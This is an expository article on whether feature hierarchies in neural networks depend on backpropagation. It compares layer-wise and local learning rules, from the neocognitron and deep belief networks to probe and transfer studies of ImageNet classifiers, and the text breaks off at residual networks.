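# Feature hierarchies in neural networks trained without global credit assignment, and what they mean for interpretability

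## Credit assignment, local learning and three meanings of a feature hierarchy

In a feature hierarchy, the layers of a neural network nearest the input detect simple patterns, such as edges and colours, and later layers represent more abstract ones, such as kinds of object. Textbooks present this as a general property of deep learning. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, for example, describes each layer as transforming its input into a more abstract representation. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, often rely on this ordering when they choose a layer to examine. But nearly all the networks on which this picture is based were trained by backpropagation, which sends information about the error at the output back through every layer. Other training procedures don't do this, and the layers they produce may not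 form the same hierarchy.

### Layers, losses and backpropagation

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. A feature is a property of the input that one can find in the activations. For example, a single unit may respond to vertical edges, or a weighted combination of many units may rise when an image contains fur. A loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct one, and training makes many small changes to the weights to lower the average loss over a set of examples.

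Before changing a weight, one has to know how much it contributed to the loss. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023) defines credit assignment as giving credit or blame to individual elements of a system for their part in its final output. This is easy for the last layer but hard for an early one, because the effect of an early weight depends on everything between it and the output.

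Backpropagation solves the problem with the chain rule of calculus. Take a network with one unit in each of two layers, an input $x$, a target $y$ and a nonlinear function $\phi$:

$$h_1 = w_1x,\qquad z_1=\phi(h_1),\qquad \hat y = w_2z_1,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$$

The weight $w_2$ affects the loss only through the output $\hat y$, so its gradient is short:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_2}=(\hat y-y)\,z_1$$

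The weight $w_1$ acts through $h_1$, $z_1$ and $\hat y$ in turn, and the chain rule multiplies the derivatives along that path:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_1}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat y}\cdot\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial h_1}\cdot\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial w_1}=(\hat y-y)\cdot w_2\cdot\phi'(h_1)\cdot x$$

Let $\phi$ be the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and let $x=2$, $w_1=0.5$, $w_2=3$ and $y=1$. Then $z_1=1$, the output is 3 and the loss is 2. The gradient is 2 for $w_2$ and $2\cdot3\cdot1\cdot2=12$ for $w_1$, so raising $w_1$ by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.12.

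With many units and layers the calculation becomes a recursion. Write $\delta_l$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sums $h_l$ in layer $l$. Then

$$\delta_l=(W_{l+1}^{\top}\delta_{l+1})\odot\phi'(h_l),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_l}=\delta_l\,z_{l-1}^{\top}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The error signal starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time. When it arrives at layer $l$ it depends on the weights of every layer above and on the error at the output. This is global credit assignment in its exact form, and training all layers together on one output loss in this way is end-to-end training.

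Neuroscientists doubt that brains could use backpropagation. In *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026) list three obstacles: each synapse would need non-local information, learning would need a separate backward phase, and the backward connections would have to mirror the forward ones. Engineers have the more practical objection that hardware must store activations until the backward pass, which uses memory and prevents layers from being updated independently (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026, *The Price of Locality*).

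### Cutting the gradient

Local learning breaks the chain. The usual tool is the stop-gradient operation, $\mathrm{StopGrad}(z)$, which returns $z$ unchanged in the forward computation and has derivative zero in the backward one. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, use it to put the two kinds of training side by side. Their network $f$ stacks the layers $f_1,\dots,f_L$, and $\ell$ compares a prediction with the label $y_i$ of example $i$. End-to-end training minimises one loss at the output:

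$$\mathcal L_{\text{E2E}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Layer-wise training minimises a sum of losses, one for each layer:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LW}}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(g_l(f_l(\mathrm{StopGrad}(z_{l-1,i}))),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $z_{l-1,i}$ is the activation that layer $l$ receives on example $i$, and $g_l$ is an auxiliary head, a small extra network that turns the layer's activations into a prediction. The heads are used only during training, and the finished network predicts from its last output.

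Layer-wise training uses the same forward computation as backpropagation, but no gradient passes from later layers to earlier ones. In the numerical example, if the first layer has a local head that multiplies $z_1$ by 1, the head predicts 1. This is already correct, so the local loss is zero and $w_1$ doesn't change. The second layer then has to remove the whole error by lowering $w_2$ from 3 to 1, whereas backpropagation would have changed $w_1$ more than $w_2$.

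The cut prevents $\mathcal L_{\text{LW}}$ from working as a single objective. If all layers train at the same time, a step that lowers layer 3's loss also changes the inputs to layer 4, which may raise layer 4's loss. Wu and colleagues make this point about the Forward-Forward algorithm, a local method that scores each layer's activations on positive and negative examples. Its combined update is not the gradient of any global objective.

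Learning can be non-local even when every layer has its own loss. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) trained several versions of one architecture, a stack of modules that each encode their input and predict what comes next. Two versions have the same predictive loss at every level. In one, gradients flow between levels, so the weights of a low level also change to reduce the losses of higher levels. Only the other, which blocks these gradients, learns locally.

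Locality also comes in degrees, and many methods backpropagate within blocks of several consecutive layers. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, made the degree of locality adjustable. In their three-layer network, degree 1 restricts a layer's rule to its own inputs, weights and outputs, degree 2 adds the next layer, and degree 3 gives every layer access to the output. At degree 2, the loss their search found for the first layer contained terms from the second layer, which they suggest may substitute for backpropagation's backward channel. However, the search had tuned those terms against a global loss, so global credit assignment shaped the rule even though the rule runs without it.

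### What reaches a hidden layer

Ororbia sorts the alternatives to backpropagation into six families by where the learning signal comes from and how the system produces it. For feature hierarchies, what the signal contains matters more than how it reaches a layer. A hidden layer (any layer between input and output) may receive some version of the output error, the label without that error, or neither.

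| Learning rule | Output error at hidden layers | Label at hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Exact | Through the error |
| Feedback alignment | Through fixed random weights | Through the error |
| Target propagation | As a target activation | Through the target |
| Equilibrium propagation; predictive coding with a settling loop | As a shift in activity | Through the shift |
| Per-layer losses with labels | None | Direct |
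| Per-layer self-supervised losses | None | None |
| Hebbian rules | None | None |

Feedback alignment still propagates errors backward from the output using the recursion for $\delta_l$, but it replaces the transposed weights $W_{l+1}^{\top}$ with a fixed random matrix. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, which introduced the method, reports performance comparable to backpropagation, so the errors can be useful for learning even when the feedback connections don't mirror the forward ones.

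Target propagation gives each layer a desired activation instead of a derivative. In the version called difference target propagation, which *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) sets out, the target for layer $l-1$ is

$$t_{l-1}=z_{l-1}+r_{l-1}(t_l)-r_{l-1}(z_l)$$

where $r_{l-1}$ is a learned approximate inverse of layer $l$. If layer $l$ is already at its target, the last two terms cancel and the layer below has nothing to correct. The targets therefore carry a processed form of the output error.

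Equilibrium propagation estimates the gradient without a backward pass. The network settles into a stable state, a small nudge towards the correct output makes it settle again, and the difference between the two states gives the gradient. Montanari and colleagues report that this gradient becomes exact as the nudge shrinks to zero.

Predictive coding, in which each level tries to predict the activity below it, is harder to place in the table. According to Wu and colleagues, its settling loop has a fixed point that recovers the backpropagation gradient, but a common variant that uses less compute drops the loop and becomes an ordinary method with per-layer losses. The blocked-gradient network of Gütlin and colleagues is also called predictive coding, and its levels receive neither labels nor an error from above. Because the name covers several rows of the table, a method has to be placed by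 its update.

Global signals can also be very coarse. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* describes rules whose only feedback is a single number, such as a reward.

Per-layer losses with labels give every layer the correct answer but no information about the mistakes later layers make. Self-supervised losses take their target from the data, such as the next frame of a video. Hebbian rules have no target. In the simplest, the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ changes in proportion to the product of their activities, $\Delta w_{ij}\propto z_iz_j$. Erkki Oja's refinement subtracts $z_i^2w_{ij}$ from this product to keep the weights from growing without limit. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) describes an attempt to build a visual system with label-free rules like these.

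*A Theory of Local Learning* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2015) argues that a hidden layer that learns from its inputs alone, without target information, cannot in general find weights at which the gradient of the output loss is zero. The gradient for a hidden weight is an average, over examples, of a backpropagated error times an input activity. Because the error depends on the targets, the weights at which the gradient is zero also depend on them, except in trivial cases.

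Giving every layer the labels removes only part of this difficulty, because the backpropagated error also depends on the weights above, and a locally trained layer receives no information about those weights. Layer-wise training is therefore likely to miss the optimum of the output loss, but the features it learns may still be useful and may still form a hierarchy.

Methods without global credit assignment can still use gradients, but not the gradient of the output loss. A per-layer loss trains its layer by gradient descent through the head, and a block of layers may have a full backward pass within it. Montanari and colleagues show that even the plain Hebbian rule amounts to gradient descent on the energy $-\tfrac12 z^{\top}Wz$, where $z$ is the vector of activities.

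### Three properties under one name

Progressive separability means that the task's classes become easier to separate linearly, step by step, with depth. Researchers measure it with linear probes, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed as a general tool. To build one, they run labelled examples through the network, record the activations $h_k$ at layer $k$, and fit the classifier

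$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k+b)$$

where softmax turns scores into class probabilities. Fitting minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the correct class has high probability, and a stop-gradient keeps the probe from altering the network. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no poor local optima in which to get stuck. Large layers need trimming first: for ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over image positions. Error on held-out images then fell from 99% for a probe on the input to 31% for one on the last block.

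A probe measures how well a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer holds. Each layer gets all its information from the layer before it, so it cannot contain more information about the label. Probe accuracy can still rise with depth because the layers rearrange the information into a form that is easier for the probe to use. Some of that rearrangement happens without learning. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw probe error drop from 8% to 2% across the layers of a network with random weights, so a probe curve needs to be compared with one from an untrained network.

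A linear auxiliary head is the same classifier as a linear probe, but with the stop-gradient in a different place. The probe's stop-gradient sits between the layer and the classifier, so training the probe leaves the layer unchanged. The head's sits below the layer, so training also changes the layer to improve the head's predictions. Every layer in a network with linear heads and labels is therefore trained directly for linear separability, which in the middle of an end-to-end network is a by-product of the output loss.

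Compositional dependence means that later features are computed from earlier learned ones and fail without them. Ablation tests this by removing or scrambling an earlier feature, running the network again and measuring the later features. In a network where each layer feeds only the next, destroying a whole layer ruins everything above it regardless of what the layer had learned, so it is more informative to remove one learned feature or replace the trained weights with random ones. Perin and colleagues ran a related comparison on a small digit task. Accuracy was 63% with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights and the other two trained by backpropagation, against 71% with all three trained. Because the later layers adapted to the random features during training, this comparison measures how much learning in the first layer adds, which is a weaker test than checking whether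 a finished network depends on that learning.

Later layers in a deep network do not necessarily depend on the earlier ones. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. It trained successfully, and probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

Layer-role differentiation means that different layers do different jobs, such as keeping, compressing or classifying information. To detect it, Sakamoto and Sato estimated how strongly each layer's activations depend on the input and on the label. Their measure builds on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which starts from two tables of pairwise similarities among $m$ examples, say $K_X$ for the inputs and $K_Z$ for the activations:

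$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_XHK_ZH)}{(m-1)^2}$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts averages. The value is high when examples with similar inputs also have similar activations. A second calculation, with labels in place of inputs, measures dependence on the label. Sakamoto and Sato plotted a normalised version for each layer during training. A layer is compressing if its dependence on the input falls while its dependence on the label stays high. The measure can give a different picture from a probe. They found that the middle layers of end-to-end networks depended more on the label than those of layer-wise networks, although classes were less separable in the end-to-end layers.

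A small artificial example shows that a network can have one of the three properties while mostly lacking the other two. Let the input be four numbers $b_1,\dots,b_4$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the label be their product. The first block of the network multiplies $b_1$ by $b_2$ and passes on the other two numbers, the second multiplies the result by $b_3$, and the third multiplies by $b_4$. Compositional dependence is complete, since scrambling $b_1b_2$ reduces the output to chance. Progressive separability is absent, because before the third block no weighting of the available numbers achieves a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. A linear probe therefore stays at 50% accuracy and then jumps to 100%. The blocks also hardly differ in role, since each performs the same multiplication.

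An example of the opposite case is a network in which every layer passes on all its input and adds one new detector computed directly from the pixels. Probe accuracy can rise with depth because the classifier has more detectors to use, but deleting the detector from layer 1 doesn't change the one from layer 5.

The source of the learning signal also matters in the multiplication network. If the first block is trained to predict the label through a linear head, and can only multiply two of the numbers or pass them all on, the head stays at chance with every option. The local loss therefore does not favor computing $b_1b_2$. A loss at the output does favor it, but only once the later blocks have begun to use the product.

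## 1980 to 2011: feature hierarchies learned one layer at a time

Researchers first demonstrated learned feature hierarchies in networks trained without global credit assignment. The earliest well-known example dates from 1980, six years before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular. In 2009, a network trained one layer at a time on unlabelled images learned a clear progression from edges to object parts to whole objects.

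### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima based the design in *Neocognitron* (1980) on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's model of the visual cortex, in which cells at later stages respond to more complicated features and are less sensitive to their exact position. The neocognitron is a chain of modules, each with a layer of S-cells followed by a layer of C-cells. S-cells detect features through adjustable connections, and C-cells pool the S-cells' responses through fixed connections. S-cells are arranged in planes. All the cells in a plane have the same input weights but receive input from different places, so the plane applies one feature detector across the whole image. A C-cell responds whenever at least one S-cell in a small patch of one plane responds strongly, so it keeps responding if the feature moves a little.

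The S-cells learn by competition. When a pattern appears, the cells from different planes that look at roughly the same place compete, and the one with the largest output wins. If a plane has several winners, only the strongest counts. That cell then strengthens each input connection in proportion to the activity arriving through it:

$$\Delta a(k,\nu)=q\,c(\nu)\,u(k,\hat n+\nu)$$

Here $\hat n$ is the winner's position, $u(k,\hat n+\nu)$ is the output of the cell at offset $\nu$ from it in plane $k$ of the layer below, $q$ sets the speed of learning, and $c(\nu)$ decreases with distance. An inhibitory connection grows at the same time and stops the cell from responding when irrelevant features are also present. The other cells in the winner's plane copy its changes, while planes without a winner stay as they are, so different planes come to detect different features. This is a Hebbian rule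 with competition added. The copying requires distant cells to change together, and Fukushima didn't know how real synapses might do that, but the copying carries no information about labels or output errors.

Fukushima simulated three modules with 24 planes per layer and an input of 16 × 16 cells. He showed the network the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, at random positions. Afterwards each digit activated exactly one cell in the last layer, and that cell did not respond to the other four digits. Shifts and small distortions of the digits did not change these responses. Ten digits were much harder. The network could learn them, but a small change in its parameters or in how he presented the patterns could spoil the result. He suspected that 24 planes were too few, but he didn't have enough computer memory to try more.

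The fixed wiring builds in part of this hierarchy by making later cells respond to larger regions and tolerate larger shifts. Learning determines only which feature each plane detects. To explain how the network might recognise an "A", Fukushima sketched a first module that detects pieces of the letter, such as its peak, and a second that responds to the right arrangement of pieces. The sketch was an example rather than a record of what the simulated planes had learned. The simulation is good evidence that local learning can support recognition in a multilayer network, but weaker evidence about which features the intermediate layers learn.

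### Greedy training of deep belief networks

For years after backpropagation became popular, networks with many layers usually did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often did worse. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, got around the problem by training one layer at a time. Their building block, the restricted Boltzmann machine, has a set of visible units $v$ that hold the data and a set of hidden units $h$. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within either set. The machine assigns an energy to each combination of on and off states:

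$$E(v,h)=-\sum_{i,j}v_iW_{ij}h_j-\sum_i c_iv_i-\sum_j b_jh_j,\qquad P(v,h)\propto e^{-E(v,h)}$$

Combinations with low energy are probable. For a given $v$, hidden unit $j$ is on with probability $\sigma(b_j+\sum_i v_iW_{ij})$, where $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. An ordinary layer does the same computation, so a trained machine can serve as a layer of a feedforward network.

Training makes the data more probable under the model. The gradient for a weight is a difference between two averages:

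$$\frac{\partial \log p(v)}{\partial W_{ij}}=\langle v_ih_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle v_ih_j\rangle_{\text{model}}$$

The second average is slow to compute, because the model has to generate samples until their statistics stop changing. Contrastive divergence shortens this process. It infers the hidden states from the data, reconstructs the visible units from them, infers the hidden states again, and stops after one or a few rounds. Suppose that pixel $i$ and hidden unit $j$ are on together in 60% of cases with real data and in 40% with reconstructions. The weight between them then rises in proportion to the difference, 0.2. The update uses only the activity of the two units that the weight connects.

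A deep belief network stacks these machines by a greedy procedure, meaning that each step does the best it can for one layer and ignores the layers still to come:

1. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine on the images.
2. Freeze its weights and compute its hidden activations for every image.
3. Train a second machine with those activations as its data.
4. Freeze the second machine and continue upwards in the same way.

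Hinton and colleagues could show why an extra layer should help. For any distribution $Q(h|v)$ over the first layer's hidden states,

$$\log p(v)\ \ge\ \sum_h Q(h|v)\big[\log p(h)+\log p(v|h)\big]-\sum_h Q(h|v)\log Q(h|v)$$

Freezing the first machine fixes both $Q(h|v)$ and $p(v|h)$. Only $p(h)$, the model's probability for each hidden pattern, can still change, and training the second machine on the first one's activations improves this term. Each new layer therefore raises a lower bound on the probability of the images. Layer-wise classification losses have no such link to a single objective. The guarantee holds only if the new machine starts from the old one's weights and follows the full gradient, which contrastive divergence does not do. The bound also concerns only the probability of the images, so it does not imply that higher layers represent anything more abstract.

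On MNIST, Hinton and colleagues trained hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. They supplied the labels only as extra input to the top machine, so the first two hidden layers learned without them. Greedy training alone gave 2.49% test error, compared with 1.51% for the best comparable backpropagation network in their table. Because the lower layers stop being optimal once the higher ones have learned, the researchers added a second phase to revise them. In its upward pass, each layer's activity trains the connections that reconstruct the layer below. In its downward pass, the top layers generate activity for the lower ones, which trains the connections that infer causes from data. Error fell to 1.25% after this phase. No classification error travels backward in it, but information from the higher layers reaches the lower ones, so the 1.25% isn't a result of purely layer-wise learning.

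Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, replaced the second phase with ordinary backpropagation through the whole network. They also tried replacing Boltzmann machines with autoencoders, small networks that learn to reconstruct their input. Their networks had three hidden layers, except for a shallow one with a single hidden layer. In a second version of the experiment, they cut the last hidden layer to 20 units.

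| Training before backpropagation | MNIST test error | With 20 units in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machines, no labels | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Autoencoders, no labels | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Layer-wise classifiers, with labels | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| None | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| None, shallow network | 1.9% | 5.0% |

The layer-wise classifiers did worse than either unsupervised method. Bengio and colleagues suggested that this kind of training is too greedy, since a layer may discard information about the label that a single hidden layer can't use but several layers together could. This is an early description of information collapse, in which early layers discard information that later layers need. Training a layer to model or reconstruct its input encourages it to keep such information.

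Training without labels also rewards a layer for keeping information that is no use for the task. Bengio and colleagues tried to predict returns on cotton futures, where the structure of the inputs is only weakly related to the target. The error was 35.8% after layer-wise training without labels, and it fell to 31.4% when they added a label-based gradient to the first layer's updates. They also found that training all the layers at once, each on its own objective, worked at least as well as training them in sequence.

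### Edges, object parts and objects

Deep belief networks of this kind needed separate weights for each position in an image, so they were hard to use on anything much larger than a digit. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, shared the weights across positions, as Fukushima had, and added a probabilistic form of pooling. It divides the detection units for each feature into small square blocks, for example 2 × 2, and allows at most one unit in a block to be on. If $I_r$ is the input to unit $r$ of a block, then

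$$P(h_r=1\mid v)=\frac{e^{I_r}}{1+\sum_s e^{I_s}}$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for the possibility that every unit is off. The pooling unit is on exactly when one of the units in its block is. Training was greedy, as before, and used no fine-tuning.

The first experiment used photographs of natural scenes from the Kyoto dataset. The 24 filters in the first layer became detectors for edges at particular orientations, and many of the 100 filters in the second layer responded to contours, corners, angles and surface boundaries. The network failed to learn the edge detectors without an additional term in the objective that kept most units inactive most of the time, so the input data and the stacking were not enough to produce even the first level of the hierarchy.

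Lee and colleagues then kept a first layer trained on natural scenes and added two layers, which they trained on up to 100 images from a single category of Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. For faces, the second layer learned features that look like parts of a face, and the third combined these into something close to whole faces. Cars, elephants and chairs gave similar results. To measure this change, they tested how well individual features distinguish faces, motorbikes and cars, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a feature that picks out its category perfectly.

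| Layer | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The large rise from the first layer to the second is difficult to interpret, because the first layer had learned from natural scenes and the second from the category it was tested on. The smaller rise from the second to the third is a fairer comparison. Choosing only faces for training supplies category information, even though the images had no labels. A further experiment addressed this by training on a mix of cars, faces, motorbikes and aeroplanes. The second layer learned some parts specific to one category and some shared by several, while features in the third were more specific to single categories.

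None of these measurements included an untrained baseline. Units in later layers take input from more of the image and pool over more positions, which could make them more selective even with random weights. The pictures also need some caution, because Lee and colleagues drew each second-layer filter as a weighted sum of first-layer filters, so it was bound to look larger and more complex than those filters. They showed four single categories and one mixture, and reported success on most of the others without giving a count. Caltech-101 photographs also tend to show one large object near the centre, which makes whole-object features easier to learn than in cluttered scenes.

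The classification results are less open to selection. Lee and colleagues took the two-layer network trained on Kyoto scenes, froze it, and fitted a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to its activations on Caltech-101. With 30 training images per category, accuracy was 60.5% using the first layer alone and 65.4% using both. The second layer therefore gave the classifier useful information, even though it had been trained without Caltech images or labels. On MNIST, the same approach reached 0.82% error without backpropagation, compared with 0.64% for the best method in their comparison.

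There was also some evidence that the layers worked together. Lee and colleagues blanked out the left half of a face image and let the third layer influence the second during inference. The second layer then responded as if the missing parts were there, whereas with only a single upward pass it hardly responded on that side. Higher layers did not influence lower ones during learning, though, and *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2011), a later version of the paper, suggested that training all the weights jointly after the greedy phase might be better. Lee, Pham and colleagues (2009) applied the method to audio in *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks*, and found that features learned from unlabelled speech corresponded to phonemes.

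### What fine-tuning changed

Most of the best classifiers of the period were fine-tuned with backpropagation after their layer-wise training, so backpropagation could have created their hierarchies. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) compared the same units before and after fine-tuning. They trained a deep belief network with three hidden layers on an endless supply of distorted MNIST digits and searched for the input that most strongly activated each unit. First-layer units responded most strongly to strokes, second-layer units to parts of digits, and third-layer units to whole digits. This hierarchy was present before fine-tuning, and 7.5 million supervised updates made little visible difference to it, least of all in the first layer.

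The comparison network, trained by backpropagation from random weights, also had localised features in its first layer, but its second and third layers were harder to interpret. So in 2010 the orderly hierarchy looked more like a product of layer-wise training than of backpropagation. The evidence was visual and came from images of digits. Erhan and colleagues also acknowledged that a single preferred image can't show the full range of inputs that excite a unit.

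Erhan and colleagues also studied why layer-wise pretraining improved accuracy, training each design from up to 400 random starting points. With pretraining, MNIST error fell steadily as the number of hidden layers rose from one to four. Without it, error rose after two layers, and networks with five failed to train. Pretrained networks also did better on test images than other networks with the same training loss. When they repeated the experiment with 20 units in the last layer and let training run to the end, the pretrained networks had higher training error and lower test error. They concluded that pretraining acts as a regulariser, a constraint that steers a network towards solutions that work on new data, whereas Bengio and colleagues had thought it mainly made optimisation easier. In networks with small layers, the constraint reduced accuracy.

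### Why pretraining fell out of use

Erhan and colleagues expected the benefit to last because it didn't shrink in their experiments as the number of labelled examples grew. But their networks used the sigmoid function $\sigma$ and started from random weights between $-1/\sqrt{k}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs to a unit. These choices weaken backpropagation's error signal. If all layers have the same width, multiplying by the transposed weights scales the typical size of $\delta_l$ by about 0.58 at each layer, and the slope of $\sigma$, which is at most 0.25, lowers that factor to 0.14 or less. At the start of training, at most 0.3% of the signal is left after three layers.

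Rectifiers largely remove this problem. Their slope is 1 for every active unit, and if about half the units are active, random weights with variance $2/k$ keep the signal at roughly its original size. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio reported that deep rectifier networks could reach their best results on large labelled datasets without any unsupervised pretraining. Graphics processors, meanwhile, made long runs of backpropagation affordable. Layer-wise pretraining now meant an extra phase, with its own learning rates and stopping points to choose, for little or no gain in accuracy. (The word "pretraining" has since come to mean something else, usually end-to-end training on a large general dataset.)

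Researchers gave up the method for these practical reasons, not because anyone had found that its features were less hierarchical. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton himself used two graphics processors to train an eight-layer rectifier network end to end on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, without first training it layer by layer. The network won that year's ImageNet competition by a wide margin.

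## 2012 to today: how the hierarchy came to be credited to backpropagation, and how far it holds

Researchers stopped using layer-wise training at about the time they began to look closely inside large image classifiers. Nearly all the networks they examined after 2012 had therefore learned by backpropagation, and the feature hierarchy came to seem like a result of backpropagation. Three studies published between 2013 and 2016 supplied much of the evidence.

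### Features in an ImageNet classifier

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network similar to Krizhevsky's on 1.3 million labelled photographs. To find out what a unit in a middle layer had responded to, they traced its activation back to the pixels:

1. Show the network an image, keep the activation of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
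2. Undo the pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region, so the method records where that value was and puts it back there.
3. Apply the rectifier, which keeps the reconstruction positive.
4. Apply the layer's filters in transposed form, which turns the activations into a pattern in the layer below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the pattern reaches the pixels.

They did this for the nine strongest responses of each feature in a random sample. Features in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and features in layer 3 to textures and text. Layer 4 had features for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had features for whole objects, such as keyboards, in various poses. The reconstructions sometimes corrected a first impression. For example, the image patches that excited one layer-5 feature seemed to have little in common, but the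 reconstructions showed that it responded to the grass in the background.

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, a 2018 review, objects that such evidence is subjective because it usually depends on visual inspection by the people who devised the method. But Zeiler and Fergus also tested the layers quantitatively, by freezing the network and training a linear support vector machine on each layer's activations to classify photographs from Caltech-101 and its larger successor, Caltech-256.

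| Layer | Caltech-101 accuracy | Caltech-256 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

This is good evidence that classes become easier to separate from layer to layer, including classes the network had not been trained to recognise, but it is weaker evidence that backpropagation is responsible. With the same number of Caltech-101 training images, Lee and colleagues' layer-wise network had done almost as well with two layers as the end-to-end network did with its first two. The set-ups differ too much for a close comparison, but the end-to-end network has no obvious lead until its third layer.

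Zeiler and Fergus also removed layers from a copy of Krizhevsky's network and trained what was left from scratch. The full copy's top prediction was wrong for 40.5% of images. This rose to 45.4% without layers 3 and 4, 44.8% without layers 6 and 7, and 71.3% without all four. Depth clearly helped, but the experiment tests compositional dependence only weakly because the smaller networks learned new features.

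### Transfer between tasks

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues came closer to testing that dependence in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first $n$ layers of the A network, froze them, added randomly initialized layers on top, and trained the new layers on B. The new network's accuracy on B shows how useful A's features are for B. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from the B network.

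Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B almost perfectly. Accuracy then declined as more layers were transferred, and was down by 8% when only the last layer was new. The drop reached 25% when the classes were split into man-made and natural objects. Early features therefore seem to be general and later ones specific to the task, which supports the broad idea that layers have different roles.

In the control, a network kept its own first layers frozen and relearned the rest. When it kept one or two layers, it did as well as the original network (62.5% accuracy). Surprisingly, it did worse when it kept three to six, especially four or five, even though those layers had already supported a good solution to the same task. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had co-adapted, meaning their features worked together in a way the upper layers could not relearn alone.

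This is the strongest evidence in the three studies for compositional dependence, and the only result that points specifically to joint training. Greedy layer-wise training resembles the control because the lower layers never adjust to the layers above them.

The first level of the hierarchy, by contrast, seems to need no particular training method. Yosinski and colleagues noted that edge detectors and colour blobs appear in the first layer under very different objectives, including Lee and colleagues' unsupervised one. But the first level does need some kind of learning. When Yosinski and colleagues gave the first layers fixed random weights, accuracy fell quickly with one or two such layers and was near chance with three or more, although they thought other layer sizes and starting weights might do better.

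### Why backpropagation got the credit

The third study, by Alain and Bengio, used linear probes. In ResNet-50, probe error fell from each block to the next except once, when it rose by one percentage point. The improvement was almost as regular in Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, but that case is less clean because training included a second classifier attached partway up. Alain and Bengio found the regularity surprising because separability in the middle layers is only a by-product of the output loss.

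A simple argument connects the three studies. Under backpropagation, the gradient that reaches a layer depends on how the next layer uses its activations. For example, a unit in layer 5 might begin to detect wheels using a curve detector in layer 4. If a stronger response to wheels would lower the loss, the gradient also changes the curve detector so that it responds better to the curves of wheels. Over many updates, each layer learns features that the next layer can use. General features form in the early layers, where many later features can share them, and class-specific features form near the output.

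The argument is plausible, but these experiments could not test it because none of them varied the learning rule. Zeiler and Fergus varied the architecture, Yosinski and colleagues varied the classes, and Alain and Bengio compared different networks. Their comparisons with random weights show that learning matters, but not that backpropagation in particular does. Deep belief networks had already produced similar pictures without it. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon also wrote, in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2019), that it was unclear whether progressive separability is sufficient for these networks' high accuracy or merely follows from other things they do.

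### Residual networks

By then there was also reason to doubt that end-to-end networks build a new level of features at every layer. Residual networks, or ResNets, which appeared in 2015, add the output of each block of layers to its input. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, then

$$a_i^k=a_i^{k-1}+F_i^k(a^{k-1})$$

The addition gives activations and gradients a direct path through the network, which made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers.

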